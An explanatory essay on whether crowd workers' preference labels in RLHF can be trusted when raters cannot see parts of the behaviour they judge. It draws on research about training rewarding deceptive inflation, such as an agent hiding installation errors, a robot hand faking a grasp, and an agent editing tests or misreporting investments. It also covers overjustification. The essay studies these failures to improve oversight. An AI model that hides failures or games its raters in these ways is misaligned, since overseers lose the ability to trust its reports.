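# How reliable are crowd workers' preference labels for behaviour they cannot observe?

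## What a preference label records, and what the rater does not see

A preference label records that a person, called a rater, judged one of two pieces of behaviour better than the other. Developers of AI systems collect such labels when they cannot write down in code what good behaviour is. Many raters are crowd workers, who find short paid tasks through an online platform and usually have no special expertise. Raters can judge only what they see, so training can reward behaviour that only looks right. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a case in which researchers used human judgements to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The hand ended up hovering between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on the screen. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene so that raters could judge depth.

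The raters judged the picture, and in it the hand did seem to hold the object, so their mistake had little to do with carelessness. The white lines helped because somebody had noticed that the raters lacked information about depth, and the lines supplied it.

### From two clips to a trained system

The method behind the robot hand is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set out the version that later work followed. The system being trained is the policy, a rule that picks an action for each situation, and it starts by acting at random. Software sends a rater pairs of clips of the policy's behaviour, each clip one or two seconds long. Most of the raters in these experiments were contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task. They took three to five seconds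 on an average pair. They could choose either clip, call the two equally good, or say they could not compare them, in which case the researchers left the pair out of the data.

Nobody can pay people to judge everything a policy does over thousands of hours of practice, so the researchers fit a second model to the labels. This reward model gives any piece of behaviour a score, and the fitting adjusts the scores until they predict the raters' choices as well as possible. The link between scores and choices is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

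$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Here r(A) is the score of clip A, summed over its length, and P(A ≻ B) is the chance that a rater prefers A to B. The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. If A scores 1 point higher, it is 73%, and if A scores 3 points higher, it is 95%. Adding ten points to both scores changes nothing, because only the difference matters. Chess ratings work in much the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other.

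Christiano and colleagues also allowed for mistakes by assuming that one answer in ten is random. This lowers the 73% to about 71% and caps the probability of any choice at 95%, however much better one option is than the other.

The policy then learns by trial and error to raise its score. As its behaviour changes, the software draws new pairs from it for the raters, and the cycle repeats. Collecting labels throughout training matters because when the researchers collected them all at the start, a policy playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to very long rallies.

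This method takes very little human time. The researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, while the policy accumulated about 70 hours of experience. Across the experiments, raters gave feedback on less than 1% of what the policy did, so any mistake in their labels also affects behaviour that nobody looked at.

If a real grasp and a fake one look identical on camera, raters split evenly and the two get equal scores. The policy can then settle on whichever is easier, which for a robot hand is probably hovering. If the fake looks a little neater and raters choose it 73% of the time, it scores a full point higher than the real grasp, and training pushes the policy towards it. Collecting ten times as many labels would only measure that gap more precisely, because the formula has no term for what the rater could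 not see.

The same experiments are also good evidence that non-experts' labels work when the clips show what matters. On eight simulated robotics tasks with a known true score, training on 700 human labels produced results close to those from training on the true score. Depending on the task, human labels were between half as efficient and fully as efficient as error-free labels that a computer derived from the true score. However, the standard versions of these tasks penalise large torques, meaning strong twisting forces at the robot's joints, and an appendix reports that Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty because a person watching a clip cannot see torque. The change was sensible for their purpose, but it meant that the score left out something the raters could not judge, and the owner of a real robot would want to know if it was straining its joints.

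### Four ways for behaviour to be out of sight

Researchers call it partial observability when a rater sees only part of what happened. A hidden fault is a defect that does not show in the part the rater sees. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) note that earlier theoretical work on RLHF assumed raters see everything that happened, and they formally model what raters believe about the part they do not see. Behaviour can go unseen in at least four ways, which need different remedies.

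When a chatbot reads web pages to answer a question, the user gives the answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down without opening those pages. If the chatbot misread a source, or never found one and guessed, the answer may read just as well.

Some facts are true at the time of rating but do not appear on the rater's screen. Lang and colleagues give the example of an assistant that installs software by typing commands. When the installation fails, the assistant can let the error message appear or redirect it to a place where the computer discards it. The software does not work in either case, but redirecting the message leaves a clean log. A rater who takes a clean log as a sign of success will prefer it, and so reward the assistant for hiding the failure. The depth of the robot hand and the torque in its joints are also missing from the screen.

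Raters cannot see consequences that come after the behaviour they are shown. A two-second clip of a walking robot does not show whether it falls over in the third second. The delay can be far longer for financial advice, or for a program that will break once it has more users. A better recording would not help in these cases, because the harm has not happened yet when the rater gives the label. Waiting would help, but few developers will delay training for a year to see how the advice turned out.

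Raters may lack the time or skill to check material even when all of it is on the screen, as with a log of several thousand lines. Lang and colleagues also describe an assistant that clutters its output with needlessly long logs. Time is often the main constraint. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a freelance communications expert, hired through a platform to work for a leading AI laboratory, whose client sharply cut the time allowed for each task. Workers who ran over lost their pay for the task, so reading a long document to the end could mean working for nothing.

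Raters may also lack the skill to judge what they can see. The essayist circe, in *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, describes a friend who labelled mathematical reasoning for Outlier, a subsidiary of the data company Scale AI. He found the first wrong line in a model's argument and wrote the correct step, and the model tried again from there. It typically took up to three or four corrections to get the whole argument right. A rater who didn't know the mathematics could study the same argument for hours without finding the wrong line.

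These categories overlap in practice. Showing the rater the complete log supplies the missing steps, but the fault may then be in a part of the log that nobody has time to read.

### When all the raters agree and all are wrong

Reliability is how consistent labels are across raters or occasions, and validity is how well they track what they are meant to measure. Suppose ten raters compare the hovering hand with a second hand that has a real but clumsy hold on the object. All ten prefer the hovering hand, and all ten prefer it again when they see the same pair a week later. Their labels are perfectly reliable, but all twenty are wrong as answers to the question of which hand is holding the object.

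The labels are a valid record of which hand looks better from that camera, but the developer wanted to know about the grasp itself, and the raters could judge only what the camera showed. Hiring more raters does not solve this problem. Independent mistakes tend to cancel out over many raters, but raters who all see the same camera view will miss whatever it hides.

Random disagreement also makes preference labels less reliable, whatever they are meant to track. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, distinguish inconsistency in one rater's choices, disagreement between raters, and disagreement between raters and the researchers who hired them. For the last of these, they cite Daniel Ziegler and colleagues, who compared their own choices with those of freelance workers from Scale AI. The two groups agreed 38%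 of the time on a task about the sentiment of a text and 46% of the time on summaries. Each choice was among four texts, so guessing would give about 25% agreement. The researchers' choices were an unreliable standard for judging the workers' accuracy, since the researchers agreed with each other only 60% of the time on a small subset of the tasks.

For a question of taste, there may be no better standard than the rater's preference. But whether the hand is holding the object or the software runs is a question of fact, which the word "preference" somewhat obscures. When raters cannot see what matters, their labels are partly reports of facts they did not witness, so survey research on such reports is a useful comparison.

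### Who supplies the labels in 2026

Crowd workers are still part of the process. The document Anthropic published with its model Claude Opus 4.8 has a section on them. According to the text reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that compares platforms' terms, the company engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection", among other tasks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* cites an August 2026 Anthropic report that roughly 50,000 people with access to its human feedback platforms generated around 133 million exchanges between May 2025 and April 2026. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models as well as rate fixed sets of answers, so the figures measure the workforce and give little indication of the number of preference labels.

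Some preference labels come from hired contractors and professionals rather than anonymous workers paid pennies per task. In 2020, for *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI hired a few contractors to compare summaries instead of using Mechanical Turk, Amazon's open marketplace for small online tasks. Demand has since moved towards professionals. Hornstein and Weinberg, in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, report on start-ups that contract with lawyers, medical doctors and holders of doctorates to grade models' answers. One of these firms, Mercor, passed $1 billion in annualised gross revenue early in 2026, as ZDNet Korea's *[AI는 지금] AI가 일자리 뺏는다더니…의사·변호사 몸값 더 뛰었다, 왜?* relays. Mercor says it has around 30,000 professionals on its platform each week. beSpacific repeats Scale AI's claim to have more than 700,000 graduates, which also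 serves as advertising for the company.

People in this trade use the word "expert" loosely. 科技迷M (2026), in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*, describes two jobs that Katya, a former content marketer, did for Mercor. In the first, she wrote questions for a chatbot, ideal answers to them, and detailed criteria that a good answer must meet. Each task took several hours. In the second, she assessed conversations between a chatbot and real users, many of them apparently Malaysians and Vietnamese practising their English, for tone and for how well the chatbot had followed instructions. The second job is close to what crowd workers have always done. Futurism likewise mentions a video editor who had spent six months captioning and rating clips for Mercor.

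The lists of criteria address a weakness in the older labels. According to 科技迷M, chatbots trained on ratings were good at sounding clever but still too unreliable to be of much use. Programming was the exception, because a computer can keep testing whether code runs throughout training. The laboratories then began paying professionals to write standards for work that has no such test. The description of the chatbots is a journalist's summary, not a measurement, but it is what we would expect if raters judge answers by how they look.

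Developers can do without a rater when a test exists. In *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course, Lambert describes preference pairs that software builds automatically, such as a correct solution to a mathematics problem paired with an incorrect one. Developers can also have a language model compare the answers. This has an advantage for long logs because a model does not lose attention through boredom, but a model that sees only the final answer cannot see the missing steps any more than a person could.

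Crowd labels are still in use, but outsiders cannot work out how the work is divided among crowd workers, experts, models and automatic tests. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* lists both human annotation and model-generated data among Anthropic's sources. Lambert considers the collection of preference data the most opaque part of post-training, and he counts the balance between human and AI feedback among the field's open questions. Automatic tests probably take over the tasks where a label would be easiest to check against the truth, leaving raters with more of the tasks where checking is hard.

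Agents, meaning systems that carry out long jobs on their own with software tools, make this worse. In the 2017 experiments, a rater spent three to five seconds on a pair of clips that together lasted two to four seconds, so the rater could watch both in full. Christiano and colleagues found that for longer clips, the time people needed grew roughly in proportion to the length. If an agent works for four hours and the rater has ten minutes, the rater's time is about 4% of the running time. That percentage is only a rough guide, because a person can skim a log faster than real time, and an agent can write one faster than anyone can read it.

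Every kind of unseen behaviour increases with the length of the job. A longer job has more steps to leave out and more files and accounts in which something may have changed. An early mistake can do harm for hours, and the rater has a longer record to check in the same amount of time. The rater may end up relying on the agent's own report of what it did. Lang and colleagues imagine an AI system that manages someone's money and tells the owner that the investments are growing when they are not. They leave that case out of their analysis, which assumes that what the rater sees depends only on the state of the world and never directly on what the system tells her.

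## Working out what raters see and what they assume about the rest

Two raters can look at the same clean installation log and draw different conclusions. One assumes everything worked, while the other suspects that the assistant discarded an error message. Their labels will then differ, even if they want the same thing from the software. To predict what training on such labels will reward, a developer has to specify both what the raters see and what they will infer from it. Lang and colleagues built a mathematical model of this, with examples small enough to work through by hand.

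### Adding the rater's belief to the formula

In the model, the world passes through a series of states. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, including details that aren't displayed, such as a discarded error message. Each state has a reward, and the return G(s) of a sequence of states s is the sum of its rewards. The policy has access to the states, but the rater sees only an observation o, such as a log, and different sequences can produce the same log.

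The new ingredient is the belief B(s | o), the probability that the rater gives to the sequence s after seeing o. It can be any set of probabilities that add up to 1, however badly they match the facts. The rater values what she sees at the average return of the sequences she thinks possible, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is:

$$V(o) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid o)\, G(s)$$

She then chooses between two observations by the Bradley-Terry formula, with V in place of the true scores:

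$$P(o \succ o') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(V(o) - V(o'))}}$$

The number β measures how consistently she picks the option she values more. The calculations below set it to 1. If she sees everything, V equals G and the formula is the ordinary one.

This imagined rater is better than a real one in most ways. She wants the right things, knows what every outcome is worth and makes no arithmetic errors. Lang and colleagues say that people do not choose like this. They call the assumption optimistic because they expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad as the ones they derive from it.

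Ordinary RLHF ignores the rater's belief about what they didn't see and fits scores to full sequences as though the rater had seen them. If each state always produces the same observation, then with unlimited comparisons each sequence's score equals the value V of what the rater sees of it, up to a constant. Training then favours the policy with the highest average V (its apparent return), regardless of its true return (the average of G). Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains the policy on the labels without a separate reward model, has the same problem.

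### Raters who trust a silent log

In the main example, the agent has to install the drivers for an Nvidia graphics card and then CUDA, a software package that needs those drivers. It earns 1 point for installing the drivers and 10 points for installing CUDA, and loses 5 points if it tries to install CUDA and fails. If it hides the failure by redirecting the error message, it loses a further r points, where r is how much the rater dislikes concealment.

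After installing the drivers, the agent can stop, install CUDA with normal logging, or install it with error messages redirected. A successful installation leaves the same message in the log with or without redirection. The log contains no message about CUDA if the agent stops or if the installation fails with its errors redirected, which is a hidden failure. Let h be the rater's suspicion, the probability she gives to a hidden failure when the log contains no message about CUDA.

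| What happened after the drivers | Log entry about CUDA | True return | Return the rater assigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent stopped | None | 1 | 1 − h(5 + r) |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | None | −4 − r | 1 − h(5 + r) |
| CUDA failed, error logged | Error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA installed | Success | 11 | 11 |

The rater cannot tell the two silent logs apart, so she gives them the same value. It is an average of 1, with weight 1 − h, and −4 − r, with weight h. Hiding a failure looks better than admitting it whenever

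$$1 - h(5 + r) > -4, \quad\text{that is,}\quad h < \frac{5}{5 + r}$$

If r is 1, the threshold is 5/6, or about 83%. A rater who is 80% sure that the agent has hidden a failure will still tend to prefer the silent log to an honest error message, because the honest log makes the failure certain, while the silent one leaves a 20% chance that nothing went wrong. A stronger dislike of concealment lowers the threshold, to 50% if r is 5 and to 20% if r is 20. A rater who has no objection to concealment as such will prefer the silent log if they have any doubt that it hides a failure.

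Suppose r is 1 and the rater thinks a hidden failure is as likely as not. She values the silent log at −2 and the honest failure at −4, so she picks the silent log 88% of the time. If she had seen everything, she would have picked the honest failure 73% of the time. If CUDA installs successfully in half of all attempts, the policy of logging normally has a true return of 3.5, and its return also appears to be 3.5. The policy of redirecting errors has a true return of 3, but its return appears to be 4.5, so training will produce that policy.

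Lang and colleagues checked the threshold in simulations that varied both the penalty and the suspicion. The trained agent switched from hiding errors to logging normally exactly where the formula predicts.

Making raters more suspicious works when the installation is worth attempting, which in this example means a success rate above one third. If only one attempt in ten succeeds, the agent should install the drivers and stop, for a return of 1. But stopping leaves a silent log, which a rater with 90% suspicion values at −4.4, while an honest attempt at CUDA has an apparent and a true return of −2.5. Training therefore produces an agent that attempts an installation that will probably fail, because the error message shows the rater that the agent wasn't hiding anything.

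No level of suspicion among raters fixes this. An agent that redirects its errors produces the same log as one that stops, with no errors shown, except that the installation occasionally succeeds and the log records it. So as long as success is possible, redirecting looks better than stopping. If raters are too trusting, they reward hidden failures, and if they are suspicious enough to avoid that, they reward pointless attempts.

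### Raters who distrust a silent log

In the mirror example, the agent installs the programming language Python and can then install NumPy, a package for numerical work. By default, the NumPy installer logs only errors, so a successful installation adds nothing to the log. The agent can also add an option that prints a long account of the installation, which the rater would rather not read. If the agent instead stops after Python, the log is the same as after a successful default installation of NumPy.

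Installing NumPy quietly is worth 5 points, a long log reduces this by r, and a failure costs 1 point. Let t be the rater's trust, the probability she gives to a quiet success when the log is silent about NumPy. Stopping then has an apparent value of 5t. The long log hides nothing, so its apparent value is its true one, p(5 − r) − (1 − p), where p is the chance that the installation works. The long log looks better than stopping if

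$$t < \frac{p(6 - r) - 1}{5}$$

When p is 50% and r is 1, the threshold is 30%. The next table gives the average value of each course of action in that case. It omits Python's value because that is the same in every row.

| What the agent does about NumPy | True value | Apparent value if t = 10% | Apparent value if t = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs it with the default log | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
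| Installs it with the long log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Does not install it | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

The default log is the best choice, but raters never reward it most. Installing with it always looks worse to them than not attempting the installation, because both earn the same credit when the installation works, but a failed installation shows an error. Trusting raters therefore reward an agent that doesn't attempt the installation, while distrustful raters reward the long log. In the simulations, the agent again switched roughly where the formula predicts, except in four settings where it used the long log although the formula predicted that it would not attempt the installation.

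Logging one short line on success would solve the problem. The rater could then tell a quiet success from no attempt, and see each course of action as being as good as it is. In both examples, the developer would gain more by changing what the log records than by looking for the right amount of trust.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define the two kinds of failure by the rater's errors. For any sequence of states, the overestimation error is the amount by which the rater's value exceeds the true return, or zero if it does not. The underestimation error is the amount by which it falls short, or zero if it does not. Averaging each error over the state sequences a policy produces gives Ē⁺ for overestimation and Ē⁻ for underestimation.

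A policy shows deceptive inflation, compared with a reference policy, if its average overestimation error and apparent return are both higher. The agent that redirects error messages is an example. The behaviour counts as deceptive, regardless of intent, because it produces false beliefs and the training rewards it for doing so.

Overjustification means that a policy has a lower average underestimation error than the reference policy but also a lower true return. The policy informs the rater better but gives up too much return to do so. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly hour with an adviser reporting on the past week, when fifteen minutes would be enough, and leaves no time to discuss what to do next. Two examples are the long NumPy log and the CUDA attempt whose only advantage is that the rater can see it fail.

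They prove in Theorem 4.5 that these are the only ways for training to go wrong in this setting, assuming that each state always produces the same observation and that the rater follows the choice formula above. A policy with the best possible apparent return but not the best true return must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both when compared with a policy that has the best true return but not the best apparent return.

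The proof needs only a little algebra. The rater's value minus the true return is always the overestimation error minus the underestimation error, because at most one of the two is above zero. Averaging over everything a policy π does gives

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \bar{E}^{+}(\pi) - \bar{E}^{-}(\pi)$$

where J_obs is the apparent return and J the true one. Moving from the truly best policy to the best-looking one raises J_obs and lowers J, so the left-hand side goes up. The right-hand side can go up only if overestimation rises or underestimation falls. If overestimation rises, the apparent return has risen with it, which is deceptive inflation. If underestimation falls, the true return has fallen with it, which is overjustification.

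With the hidden CUDA errors, the gap between apparent and true return rises from 0 to 1.5, entirely because raters overestimate the agent. With distrustful raters and the long NumPy log, the gap goes from −2.25 to 0 because the raters no longer underestimate the agent. When trusting raters reward the agent for skipping NumPy, overestimation rises from 0 to 4.5 and underestimation falls from 0.25 to 0, so both failures occur at once.

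The theorem does not quantify the damage, which might be a tiny fraction of a point, and it does not cover policies that have not finished training. Policies can also conceal things the agent does not control. In another of the paper's examples, the policy hides bad luck and gives up some reward to reveal good luck.

Lang and colleagues show that a rater who knew exactly how the policy behaves, and reasoned perfectly about its environment, would give it the right value on average even without looking at anything. A rater who knew that the agent always attempts CUDA with errors redirected would read every silent log as a hidden failure, so the agent would gain nothing by hiding errors. So the problem is that raters' assumptions don't match what the policy does. Training keeps changing the policy, and a crowd worker who labels one batch and moves on to another job has little chance to notice.

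### When knowing the belief is not enough

If the developer knows what raters believe, the software could search for rewards that would have produced the observed labels given that belief, without assuming that the raters saw everything. Lang and colleagues ask how much this search can recover if the developer knows B exactly and has unlimited labels.

The labels reveal V for every observation, up to a constant. They reveal the true return only if no other set of rewards would lead to the same V, and in the CUDA example many others would. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent redirected its errors. Suppose raters who see this log think the two cases equally likely. The true reward is 10 points in both cases, so the raters value the log at 10. But they would also value it at 10, and give the same labels, if a success with normal logging were worth nothing and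 a success with redirected errors were worth 20. If the software infers rewards of 0 and 20, it will train the agent to redirect its errors every time, and more labels of the same kind cannot correct this.

Lang and colleagues call this leftover freedom the ambiguity. In their notation it is

$$\ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \boldsymbol{\Gamma}$$

Here im Γ is the set of returns that some assignment of rewards to states could produce, and ker B is the set of changes in return that average to zero under the rater's belief for every observation. A change in both sets does not affect the labels. If zero is the only such change, the labels determine the true return up to a constant.

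The NumPy example has no ambiguity, although quiet success and stopping look identical there as well. The software can calculate the value of stopping after Python from other logs, which contain the same states and hide nothing. If that value is 0 and raters with 10% trust value the silent log at 0.5, a quiet success must be worth 5. This value can be recovered from the labels as long as the raters' level of trust is known, even though they were wrong about most of the silent logs they saw.

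In a small experiment, Lang and colleagues compared ordinary RLHF with a version that used the rater's exact belief, testing two settings each of the CUDA and NumPy examples. Ordinary RLHF missed the best policy in all four settings, while the version that modelled the belief found it in three. It failed in the CUDA example with a 50% success rate, where the agent still hid its errors because of the ambiguity. The same ambiguity was present in the CUDA example with a 10% success rate, and Lang and colleagues attribute the good result there to luck, so the theory explains only the two NumPy successes.

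Modelling the belief can even lead to a worse policy than ordinary RLHF. The paper includes a case where this happens with some of the rewards that fit the labels perfectly. It suggests looking for methods that act cautiously when several sets of rewards fit the labels equally well.

Another theorem shows that, if there is no ambiguity, a small error in the belief that developers attribute to raters causes only a small error in the inferred return. The bound on the error in the return is weak when the raters' beliefs barely distinguish one set of rewards from another.

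### From simulated raters to crowd workers

These experiments used a formula in place of human raters, and the software received the formula's exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of sequences. A developer with real labels can only estimate those probabilities from how often raters choose each option. If raters would choose one log 88% of the time, a hundred labels will typically give an estimate between 85% and 91%, and few developers collect that many labels on the same pair.

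The model also assumes a single rater with a single belief, whereas a crowd has many, and this affects the CUDA threshold. Suppose, with r at 1, that half the workers are certain the agent hid a failure and the other half are certain it stopped. The suspicious half choose the silent log over the honest failure 27% of the time and the others 99% of the time, or 63% overall. A single rater with 50% suspicion would choose it 88% of the time. For this one comparison, the crowd stops favouring the silent log once about 68% of workers are in the suspicious group, whereas a single rater stops favouring it at 83% suspicion. To predict the labels, the developer therefore needs to know how beliefs are spread across the crowd as well as the average belief.

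Some workers may spend only a few seconds on a pair of logs and never wonder what is missing from them. In the formula, their suspicion is zero, so 99% of the time they prefer the log with no visible error to the one that openly shows a failure. Inattention has the same effect on the labels as complete trust, though the remedy might be different.

The thresholds of 83% and 30% come from invented rewards, so they are not estimates for any real group of workers. The reasoning about which kinds of behaviour look alike still applies to real workers. To use it, the developer needs to know what the log records, but doesn't have to assume that anyone calculates an expected return.

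### Beliefs about features

A person is unlikely to assign probabilities to every possible history of a computer. Lang and colleagues list this among the limitations of their model and suggest that people form expectations about the few features that matter to them. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) develops that suggestion. In its model, a rater looks at a piece of behaviour, judges how strongly each feature is present, and adds up the value of the features she thinks she sees. The model also covers raters who can see all of the behaviour but lack the skill to judge it, since they may not notice a feature that is present.

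One of their examples is about computer code, where the features that matter are security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and whether the code is valid. A rater scores four pieces of code and misses a vulnerability in one of them. Since she never believes she is looking at a vulnerability, her scores contain no information about how much she would dislike one. The software could rate vulnerabilities as worthless, harmless or positively good and still fit her scores.

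Adding a fifth piece of code with a vulnerability that she does notice fixes this. If she gives plain valid code 5 points and this piece −3, the vulnerability lowers the score by 8 points, so the software can subtract 8 points from the code whose vulnerability she missed. She is still wrong about that code, but her mistake no longer does any harm.

This only works if the software can find the missed vulnerability itself and determine that the rater missed it. It uses her labels to learn how bad vulnerabilities are. Lang and Forré prove more generally that the true return can be recovered if the features of every possible piece of behaviour are a weighted combination of the features that raters believe they see in the examples. This condition requires that raters sometimes notice each fault that can occur. Anyone commissioning labels therefore has a reason to include some examples in which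 each important fault is obvious, even if such examples are rare in practice.

Knowledge about the rater's values can also make up for gaps in what she sees. Lang and Forré describe a hand that has to press a button somewhere on a two-by-two grid. The rater looks at the grid from below, so she can't tell the upper row from the lower one. Some ambiguity remains if the software allows for the possibility that she cares which way round the scene is, but none remains if that possibility is correctly ruled out.

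Nobody has a complete list of the features a rater considers. Lang and Forré prove that the developer doesn't need an exact model of the rater's beliefs, as long as the model is rich enough to reproduce both her values and her feedback, and leaves no ambiguity of its own. For the features, they propose using the internal activity of a large pretrained AI model as it reads the behaviour. The software would fit a reward function to the activity produced by what the rater saw, then apply the same function to the activity produced by the full record.

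For this to work, the AI model has to misinterpret what the rater sees in the same way the rater does. If the rater only lacks information, it may be enough to show the AI model only what the rater sees. If the rater lacks skill, Lang and Forré suggest instructing the AI model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using a version from partway through its training, which might share more of the rater's blind spots. They describe this part as speculative, and the paper contains no experiments. It is unclear whether telling an AI model to think like a person changes its internal representation of the facts or only its answers.

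The simplest version is close to what developers already do. They would fit the reward model to exactly what the rater saw on screen, and bring in the full record only afterwards. It is an open question whether the scores would carry over well from the screen to the full record, but developers can't try this unless someone has saved what the rater saw along with the label.

Two studies with human participants are relevant to parts of this question. In *RLHS* (2025), a system trained on feedback given with simulated hindsight served participants recruited through Prolific better than one trained with ordinary RLHF. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that people trained to follow a particular formula for preferences gave labels that fitted it better. The first study changed what the feedback took into account and the second changed how people chose,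 but neither tested belief modelling directly. A direct test would ask crowd workers what they think happened, use their answers in fitting the reward model, and check whether the resulting policy performs better when judged on what actually happened.

### A specification to fill in

Even without any modelling, a developer can write down the parts of the problem before paying for labels. The hardest part to work out is what raters assume about behaviour they cannot see. To find out, the developer can run a small pilot that shows some workers an ambiguous log and asks them, in an open question, what they think the agent did. Different workers should supply the labels later, because the question may make people suspicious. The question should also not mention hidden errors, or the pilot will mostly measure the effect of the hint.

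The example below uses the CUDA task with a concealment penalty of 1 point. The pilot results are invented.

| To write down | Example |
|---|---|
| What the labels should reward | Installing the drivers and CUDA, and reporting any failure |
| What the rater gets, and for how long | The text log, for two minutes |
| What the rater does not get | Discarded error messages; the state of the computer afterwards |
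| Different outcomes that look the same | Stopping after the drivers, and failing to install CUDA with the error hidden |
| What each outcome is worth to the developer | Stopping: 1. Hidden failure: −5. Logged failure: −4. Success: 11 |
| What pilot raters think happened | Of 20 workers, 11 say the agent stopped, 5 suspect a hidden failure and 4 had not thought about CUDA |
| What the labels will probably reward | Hiding failures, since only a quarter of the workers are suspicious |
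| Examples in which the fault is plain to see | Two logs that include the command that redirects the errors |
| What would tell the outcomes apart | A line, written by a program the agent cannot alter, stating whether CUDA was attempted and whether it works |
| What to save with each label | The exact log shown, the time spent on it and the full record of the agent's commands |

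## Instructing and training raters

A developer who knows what raters assume about a silent log can try to change those assumptions before labelling starts. Priming means changing a rater's judgements through material the rater sees beforehand, such as instructions, worked examples, warnings or a training course. In the CUDA example, the developer could add any of these sentences to the instructions:

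- "CUDA needs the drivers, so an agent that skips them cannot succeed." This adds to the rater's knowledge of the task.
- "When this agent's log is silent about CUDA, the agent has usually tried and failed." This changes the rater's beliefs about what is out of sight.
- "Choose the agent that leaves the computer in the better state, however messy its log." This gives the rater a rule for judging.
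- "Beware of hidden errors." This makes the rater readier to suspect a fault.

The sentence about silent logs is useful only if the developer knows it is true, and it may become false as training changes the agent. The developer can write "Beware of hidden errors" without knowing anything about the agent, but that warning doesn't help raters decide which logs to distrust.

### What workers take from instructions and examples

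Crowd workers generally find their instructions clear. For *Confusing the Crowd*, Wu and Quinn (2017) collected 135 Mechanical Turk tasks, each from a different client, and paid 167 workers to rate them on five-point scales. The average scores were 4.25 for vocabulary, 4.07 for the order of the instructions and 3.99 for how well the task specified the data the client wanted. The workers were less confident that they could give correct answers, averaging 3.60.

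An expert also checked the tasks against common advice for clients. Where the advice applied, 81% of the tasks clearly explained what the answers should mean, but 77% did not explain the grounds for accepting or rejecting work. Clients on Mechanical Turk can refuse to pay for work they reject, and workers have little recourse. Without knowing the grounds for rejection, a rater can't tell whether she is more likely to lose payment for missing a fault or for reporting one that isn't there, so she has to guess how suspicious to be.

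Wu and Quinn then altered a single task to break particular pieces of advice on writing instructions. They concluded that following the advice can affect results, but that workers cope with flawed instructions better than people tend to believe. This is reassuring for ordinary tasks but less helpful for hidden faults, because a rater can understand the instructions perfectly and still face an ambiguous log.

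Crowd workers can copy patterns from the examples in their instructions, even when the developer did not intend them to. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 datasets of questions that crowd workers had written to test language models. On average, about 73% of the examples in a dataset's instructions followed the same simple word pattern, as did about 61% of the workers' questions. In one dataset, Quoref, 36% of the examples asked for the name of a person or thing, as did nearly 60% of the workers' questions.

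To check whether the task itself produced such questions, the researchers compared questions collected with and without examples for two of the datasets. The pattern was much less common without examples. The copying also made the finished datasets overstate the ability of smaller models, which scored about 7% lower on average on test questions that lacked the pattern.

These workers wrote questions, whereas raters judge an AI system's behaviour, so the percentages don't apply to them. Something similar could still happen, however. If every example of a hidden fault shows a redirected error message, raters may look for redirected messages and miss an agent that edited the test it was supposed to pass. Adding more examples of the same kind would probably not help, because the datasets in which workers exaggerated the pattern already had relatively many examples.

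Parmar and colleagues suggest keeping a varied pool of examples and showing each worker a different random selection. For preference labels, this would also let the developer check whether raters who saw different examples judged the same logs differently.

### How the environment works

Raters' labels also depend on what they think an action will lead to. Shaheen, West and Zhang tested this in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* with 211 people, mostly undergraduates at Arizona State University. Participants helped an elf plan a route to a cookie across a grid with holes. Some saw grassy maps and others saw icy ones. The researchers then told them, at random, either that the ground was stable and the edges safe, or that the ground was slippery and sloped towards the cliffs.

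The elf's best route runs straight past the edges on stable ground but goes the long way round on slippery ground. Participants never saw the elf carry out a plan, so they could not find out for themselves whether it would slip. They rated how likely a slip was on a route beside the edge, then gave three kinds of feedback. In one game they gave a preference label by choosing between two routes. In another they corrected a route by dragging points on it, and in the third they placed obstacles that made the elf stop and plan again. The researchers measured how close the feedback came to the routes that are best on slippery ground.

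The text changed beliefs a great deal. People who had read that the ground was stable rated the danger 1.33 standard deviations lower on the grassy maps and 0.92 lower on the icy ones. (A standard deviation measures how much participants' scores typically vary.) People who rated the danger higher also gave more cautious feedback, by 0.45 standard deviations on grass and 0.36 on ice for each standard deviation of rated danger.

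Multiplying the two steps gives the text's effect through belief, which was 0.59 on grass (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.92) and 0.33 on ice (0.15 to 0.55). The danger rating did not account for the remaining effect of 0.48 on grass and 0.66 on ice. Belief explains a little over half of the total effect on the grassy maps and about a third on the icy ones.

Shaheen and colleagues assigned the texts at random but could not do the same with beliefs, so the link between belief and feedback is weaker evidence than the effect of the text. Some participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted, which the researchers tried to limit by describing the ground without recommending a route. They found no sign that the effect depended on the kind of feedback, so a developer probably cannot avoid the effect of raters' mistaken beliefs by asking for corrections instead of preferences.

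A few lines of text had a large effect here, and developers often know things about the environment that raters don't. For example, telling raters that the NumPy installer prints nothing when it succeeds would stop them from mistaking the lack of output for failure, but they might then reward agents that never attempt the installation.

### What the agent can do

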